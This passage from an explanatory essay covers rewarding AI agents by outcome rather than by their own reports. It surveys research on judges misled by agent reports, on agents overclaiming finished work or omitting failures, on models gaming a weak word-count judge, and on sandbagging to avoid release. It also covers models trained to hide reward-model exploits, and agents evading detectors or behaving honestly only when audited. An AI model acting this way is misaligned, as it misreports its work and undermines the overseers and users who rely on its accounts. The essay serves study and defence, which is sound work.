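The best opposing evidence comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a randomized experiment with coding agents. Three judges decided whether a patch (a proposed change to a program) had fixed a reported problem. They saw the patch alone, with the agent's closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. The experiment covered 21 agent configurations and 100 problems.

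Judges sometimes accepted patches that had failed their tests, but the agent's own message made no measurable difference to how often they did. It changed the share accepted by −1.5 percentage points for a Gemini model, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three uncertainty ranges included zero, and the highest reached 3.5 points.

The contrast is hard to explain with confidence because the two experiments differ in so many ways. One changed the commentary at every step of a task, often by inventing progress, while the other added a single message that the agent had actually written. The choice of judges probably matters too. GPT-5 mini was a judge in both experiments and was among the more robust judges in *Gaming the Judge*.

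*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that a model judge could generally detect when an agent's tool calls didn't support its claim of success. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook, and the judge correctly found that it had not met the requirement. But detecting that a task has failed may be easier than finding every unsupported claim. GPT-6 Astra was much worse at finding such claims without the checking method that Yang and colleagues built for it.

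Judges make many mistakes even when no report misleads them. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing long tasks on a computer. They paired some recordings with the instructions for a similar task, so the recorded work was competent but didn't meet the request. In one case, the instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, and the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon. The judges either received the whole recording or used tools to search through it.

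| Judge | Correct work accepted | Mismatched work rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

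These results are from the harder part of the benchmark, which Lù and colleagues selected because three other models often misjudged it. On the easier part, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 94.6%, both with tools. Being able to search the recording helped GPT-5.5 considerably but made Qwen worse. GPT-5.5 rarely accepted mismatched work, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the correct work, so an agent trained on its verdicts would often go unrewarded for doing what it was asked.

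Some failures don't appear in the record. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised a web page. When the agent judged its own changes, it accepted every one that made the results worse. A stronger model then took over as judge. It could read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and it had instructions to demand evidence and reject by default. It still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

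One change it accepted added a styled banner and a list of benefits. The judge rated this a clean improvement that would make the page easier to use, but fewer visitors took the action the page was meant to prompt. The judge had an accurate description of the change but no data on how visitors responded, so a more careful reading would not have revealed the result. A welfare predictor that reads a truthful report about Mrs. Hale's new bathroom rail likewise has no data on how the rail affected her.

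## Ways to tie the score to what happened

A developer who wants scores to follow outcomes could improve the predictor's ability to interpret text, get the text from someone else, or score a record of events instead of a text. The first option probably takes the least effort, but it can't supply facts that a report leaves out.

### Averaging over paraphrases

A language model could rewrite each report in several ways without changing the facts, and the developer could average the predictor's scores for all the versions. The versions are true in the same states, so they have the same m(d), and averaging can change only the reading error.

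Suppose the predictor gives −6 to the plain, fully detailed account of Mrs. Hale's fall and −4 to the soft, equally detailed one. If it always scores both accounts and averages the scores, the robot gets −5 whichever one it sends, so it gains nothing from soft wording. The score is still one point too high, because averaging removes the difference between wordings but not the bias they share.

This works only if the paraphrases don't all keep the original's tone. A model that rewords "an unplanned descent" may produce five other gentle phrases, so it needs instructions to include blunt ones. The model also mustn't guess at missing facts. The robot's euphemistic report left out the broken wrist, so a faithful paraphrase will leave it out too. If the robot falsely writes that Mrs. Hale did not fall, every faithful paraphrase will include the same false claim.

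Alternatively, the developer could train the predictor to score equivalent texts equally by adding a penalty of λ(U(d₁) − U(d₂))² to the loss for each equivalent pair. In the earlier calculation, a predictor learned to score softer descriptions 0.41 points higher when 60% of workers preferred them. With λ = 1 and one penalty term per comparison, the difference falls to about 0.04.

The descriptions in each pair must be equivalent. If a careless paraphraser treats helping a man "across a busy intersection" and "into a busy intersection" as the same, the penalty trains the predictor to ignore a difference that matters. The training data should therefore also include pairs with similar wording but different meanings.

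### Letting someone else write the description

When an independent person describes what happened, gentle wording is still evidence that an accident was minor, because that person has no reason to flatter the robot. Independent descriptions reduce the part of both errors that comes from the agent choosing what to write, but not the part that comes from ignorance, since a visitor usually knows less about Mrs. Hale's day than the robot does.

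Suppose a nurse visits every evening and learns about half of the falls, and the predictor relies on the nurse's reports. When Mrs. Hale falls on an otherwise average day, the score is −5 if the nurse finds out and +2 if not, so the expected score is −1.5. Preventing the fall raises the expected score by 3.5 points, half of the 7 points it adds to her welfare. The robot therefore has half the proper incentive to prevent falls, but it would have none if it could lie without consequences.

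The robot could still influence what the nurse finds. It could tidy the bathroom before the visit, or tell the nurse that the day was quiet. The installation agent that hid its error messages raised the same problem, and correcting for the nurse's limited view would require knowing what the nurse believes. Giving a second party direct access to the facts may help more. In the one domain of Advani's customer service tests where the customer could also check the system, only 3% of failures were false successes, though that domain differed in other ways.

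The describer also needs to be independent in practice. A nurse whose employer sells the robots may have a motive to write favorable reports. A second language model may also be biased toward favorable reports if its reward depends on the same score.

### Scoring events instead of accounts

If a computer records the events that matter, a developer can score them directly, without relying on a description. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built an example from 25 Infocom text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads what happens.

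A group of students learned the programming language of the games and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each line where something morally significant happens and recorded whether it is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and lying is a 1. When the game reaches a marked line under the right conditions, it outputs a code that identifies the label. The label therefore depends on what the program did, regardless of how the agent phrased its command.

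The researchers also tried to steer an agent with language models that read only text. Before each move, a model read the proposed command as a sentence beginning with "I". If the model's score crossed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which in effect banned it:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here Q(c, a) is the estimated value of action a in context c, f(a) is the model's score for how immoral the action is, and τ is the threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

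One text model was trained on the ETHICS examples of everyday moral judgment. Another was a utility model trained on the pleasantness comparisons, so it is the kind of welfare predictor this discussion began with. It banned actions whose utility was too low. For comparison, the researchers also used the event labels to choose which actions to ban. The table gives the total seriousness of harmful acts toward others per episode and the share of available points the agent earned.

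| What steered the agent | Harm per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral judgment model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Utility model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Event labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The moral judgment model reduced harm by 39%, the utility model by 22% and the event labels by 96%. In three of the games, the agent did more harm with the moral judgment model than with no steering. The utility model did better on the most serious acts, such as killing, with 0.040 per episode compared with 0.054 for the moral judgment model.

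The comparison favors the labels because the same labels measured the harm. The comparison shows how much a ban on recorded events can achieve, but not whether the students recorded the right events. The text models also had less information. "I take the lamp" could describe theft or tidying up, and a model given only the command can't distinguish the two. The experiment doesn't separate errors caused by this missing information from misjudgments by the models.

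The labels were less effective as a reward penalty than as a ban. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each labelled harmful act, harm fell only to 1.26. It was 2.15 when they used the moral judgment model instead of the labels. A welfare score used in training works more like this penalty than like the ban.

Someone also has to decide how much each event counts. Adding up the labels makes three lies as bad as a murder, but the researchers note that one could instead weight murder 100 times as heavily as theft. They intended the labels for testing agents, since feedback this complete is unrealistic during training. They could label every event because everything in a game happens in its code, unlike the events in Mrs. Hale's house.

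Even in software, a recorded outcome, such as a passed test, may not match what people want. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a test-based reward faithful only if passing the tests corresponds to success at the intended task. To check this, a language model explored each coding task's files, ran commands and read the tests. It then assessed whether the instructions gave enough information and whether the tests matched them. Removing the tasks that failed this review raised the proportion of good tasks.

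A reward based on a correct record can also be poor if predictions are compared with the record too crudely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a trial in which the judge saw the real computer output and chose whether the current model's prediction or the starting model's was closer to it. Training progressed slowly, partly because the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible.

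### Scoring the report separately from the work

Most agents still have to tell people what they did, so honest reports matter even when the score is based on events. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the work and the report separately. To test whether an evaluator can do this, they propose showing it three reports of the same work. The table applies this test to one of their cases, where an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places but had missed a chart button.

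| Report | What it says | Score for the work | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | All seven places have the tooltip | Same | Low |
| Faithful | The chart button still lacks it, but the other places have it | Same | High |
| Over-hedged | No claim about where the tooltip works | Same | Low |

If the evaluator scores the work differently depending on the report, it is giving credit for wording. The comparison includes the over-hedged report because an evaluator that penalizes only false claims would rate it as highly as the faithful one.

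In training, such an evaluator would favor saying nothing. Suppose that each false claim costs c points and that the agent's claims are wrong a fifth of the time, about the rate in Yang and colleagues' sample. A report with seven claims then loses 1.4c on average, while an empty report loses nothing. If each true claim also earns b points, a claim with probability p of being true is worth making when

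pb − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (b + c)

If a false claim loses four times as many points as a true claim earns (c = 4b), the agent should state only what it is at least 80% sure of. But rewarding every true claim would encourage padding, because the agent could easily add true but unneeded claims like "I opened the file." Credit should go to facts the reader needs, so the evaluator has to know which facts those are.

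Agents already omit bad news. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports on agents that were supposed to review a collection of files. In 52.8% of the runs where the agent didn't finish, it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. A penalty for false claims wouldn't apply to the second group, and agents in the first group could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the gap either.

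Yang and colleagues recommend feedback that identifies the claim, what is wrong with it and the record that settles the matter. They haven't tested whether training with such feedback makes reports more faithful, or whether it slows the work.

### Rewarding only the result

A simpler idea is to reward the result and ignore the report. This removes the incentive to flatter, but nothing keeps the report honest. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to admit failure and trained it 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to write an expression equal to a target number. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

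After training, the 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Half of the versions admitted failure more often than the starting model and half less often, so whether training made the model more or less honest was largely a matter of chance.

Very small differences changed the outcome. In one test, the researchers kept the data and random seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point with different random samples, and the rates ended between 11% and 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

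Feng and colleagues found the same kind of drift in the use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across versions when training gave no rule for using it. But when a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Behaviors that training specifies clearly are apparently much more likely to persist.

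Another method penalized the model for drifting from its starting behavior, but only on failed answers in the correct format. This made admissions much more consistent. It also lowered the small models' success at the task, though a larger model solved slightly more puzzles with the penalty. The method preserves whatever honesty the model already has, so it wouldn't make a dishonest model honest.

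These models are small and the tasks are puzzles, so the exact ranges may not hold for a capable agent. But the experiment is a good reason to measure honest reporting in each trained version, even if nobody rewards flattering reports.

### Training models to confess

The agent often has more information about its work than any outsider. Confession training is meant to use this information without giving the agent a reason to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the first version, tested on GPT-5 Thinking, now an old model.

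After its normal answer, the model writes a confession in response to a system message. It lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a violation.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher unless every response was a violation. Nearly all the failures to confess occurred when the model was confused, for example because it hadn't noticed its mistake.

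One experiment deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted this. But the model admitted in its confessions more and more often that the counts were wrong, eventually in almost every case.

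*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might favor honest confessions even though the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Training then favors the fake solution. A false confession may also trick the judge half the time, but an honest one only has to point out how the fake works, which is easy to do and verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward than false ones.

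A later training run made the model more likely to say that its misbehavior had violated an instruction, where it had earlier said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model may answer badly on purpose because a high score would prevent its release. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but not mention problems they didn't think to ask about.

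A more basic limitation of confession is that developers can't deduct points from a welfare score for what a robot confesses and still expect it to be candid. A robot that falsely reports no fall gets +2 for the report and a further reward for confessing, so it still has a reason to lie. If the developer used the confession to lower the score to −6, the robot would lose 8 points by confessing and would no longer have an incentive to confess honestly. Developers can still use confessions to find out how often a predictor rewards false reports.

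Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles further in *Split Personality Training*. They trained an "honest persona" in a small set of additional weights, which stay off while the model works and are switched on afterwards to review the answer. Training the reviewer therefore can't change how the model does its task.

The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit fictional quirks of a reward model and never admit it. For example, the model mentions countries' populations where they aren't relevant. The table shows how often each reviewer recognized answers that exploited a quirk and how often it correctly cleared answers that didn't.

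| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model, with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model read the same answers but missed more than half of the exploits, because it didn't know about the fictional quirks. The independent describer has a similar problem. The persona also detected 96.3% of exploits when its training included no examples related to exploiting rewards.

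Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported the result from the best of two to four prompts. They also didn't train the main model against the persona's verdicts. Neither method can reveal information the agent doesn't have, such as a fall that a robot's broken sensor failed to detect.

### Agents that learn to evade the checker

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training against an imperfect detector, as they propose, may teach agents to evade it. Their detector caught 87% of overclaims. That seems sufficient in the earlier example, where a detected lie scores −10 and catching more than two thirds of lies is enough to deter them.

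That conclusion assumes the detector is equally likely to catch every lie. Suppose it catches most kinds of lies almost every time but one kind only half the time. A lie of that kind scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 on average, compared with −6 for the truth, so training would favor the lie. As the agent switches to such lies, the detector's overall success rate falls below the 87% measured before training.

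The evidence for this is indirect. The self-praise in *Qwen-AgentWorld* swayed a judge that was scoring predictions, not checking claims against a log. After Williams and colleagues filtered their chatbot's training data, it switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them. OpenAI's weak-judge experiment suggests the opposite, since the model became more honest in its confessions even though it could fool the judge. The difference may be that confessing carried no penalty for that model, whereas an honest report of a fall loses the robot 8 points.

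A developer can check whether the agent is evading the overclaim detector by having people review a random sample of reports throughout training. If the detector finds fewer overclaims over time but the reviewers don't, the agent has probably learned to avoid the detector. The developer shouldn't use the reviews as a reward, or the agent may learn to exploit their weaknesses too.

### When there is no record of welfare

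These remedies work best when something outside the report can confirm what happened, such as a database record of whether an airline paid a refund. No such record shows whether Mrs. Hale is lonely or enjoyed her day. Other people mostly learn these things from her own descriptions.

Her own account still differs from the robot's, because she experienced the day. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-up questionnaires that would collect such accounts, for instance with the PERMA Profiler, a short measure of several aspects of flourishing. They suggest using the answers first to evaluate AI systems, and using them for training only after researchers have validated the measures for that purpose.

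People who are doing badly may be less likely to answer a survey. Suppose 200 of a robot company's 1,000 clients are doing badly, and 30% of them reply, compared with 60% of the others. Of the 540 replies, 60 come from people who are doing badly, so they make up 11% of the replies but 20% of the clients. Some people, such as those with advanced dementia, may be unable to answer.

Training on these answers also gives the robot a reason to influence them. It could wait to ask Mrs. Hale how she feels until just after her grandson calls, or keep mentioning how much it has done for her. If someone else surveyed her at a random time, the robot couldn't choose the moment, but it could still keep reminding her of its help.

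Physical measures are harder to inflate with a favorable description. A sensor can register a fall, an X-ray can show a fracture, and a hospital has a record of admissions. But these measure only parts of welfare, and an agent could improve them at the expense of the rest. A robot rewarded for preventing falls could persuade Mrs. Hale to stay in her chair all day.

Bodily signs can also mislead. Anderson and colleagues note that a woman in labor may be in great pain and extremely happy, and that an athlete may feel discomfort and pride at the same time. A predictor that relied on pain or heart rate would misjudge both people. Physical measures are most useful for specific harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as a broken wrist.

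Waiting before asking can reveal effects that nobody sees at first. After a week, Mrs. Hale may know whether the new bathroom rail helps. But many other things have happened to her by then, so it is hard to tell which of the robot's actions made a difference. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training tends to rely on whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect.

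The number of people needed can be large. Suppose a change in the robot's behavior raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 2. A standard test would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A company with many clients could run such a test for a few important decisions, but not for every sentence or action that training might reinforce.

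The model that Anderson and colleagues would train to predict eventual outcomes could provide more frequent rewards. But it would also predict welfare from text, so it would have the same weakness to flattering descriptions if the agent wrote part of that text. Critics call long-term measurement too noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They also want the follow-ups to collect as little data as possible.

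Random audits could make a small number of good measurements go further. Suppose that an auditor investigates a random share a of days and assigns each a score A. On the other days, the robot gets the predictor's score U. On audited days, it gets

U + (A − U) / a

The average reward is then A, whatever the robot wrote. With audits on 5% of days, a robot that lies about the serious fall gets +2 on 95% of such days and 2 − 8/0.05 = −158 on the rest. This averages −6, the same as telling the truth, so a small extra penalty for lying makes it worse than telling the truth. Preventing a fall also raises the average reward by as much as the auditor thinks it helped.

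One drawback of this method is that the model has to learn from rare and very large penalties. Another is that each one-point error in the auditor's score for a day changes that day's reward by 20 points. These errors average out only if the auditor is as likely to be too harsh as too lenient.

The robot also mustn't be able to predict the audits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that a model that strongly seeks reward may behave honestly only because it infers that someone is grading honesty. A robot that recognizes audited days could tell the truth on those and lie on the others. The developer should therefore wait until the robot has sent its reports before choosing which days to audit, and the audits have to rely on evidence that still exists by then.

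An auditor can confirm a broken wrist days later, but has to ask Mrs. Hale whether she is lonely. She may hide her loneliness because the robot is in the room, or because she fears that admitting it will send her to a nursing home. The auditor can send the robot out and ask her son and neighbors what they have noticed, but that fear may still affect what she tells all of them.
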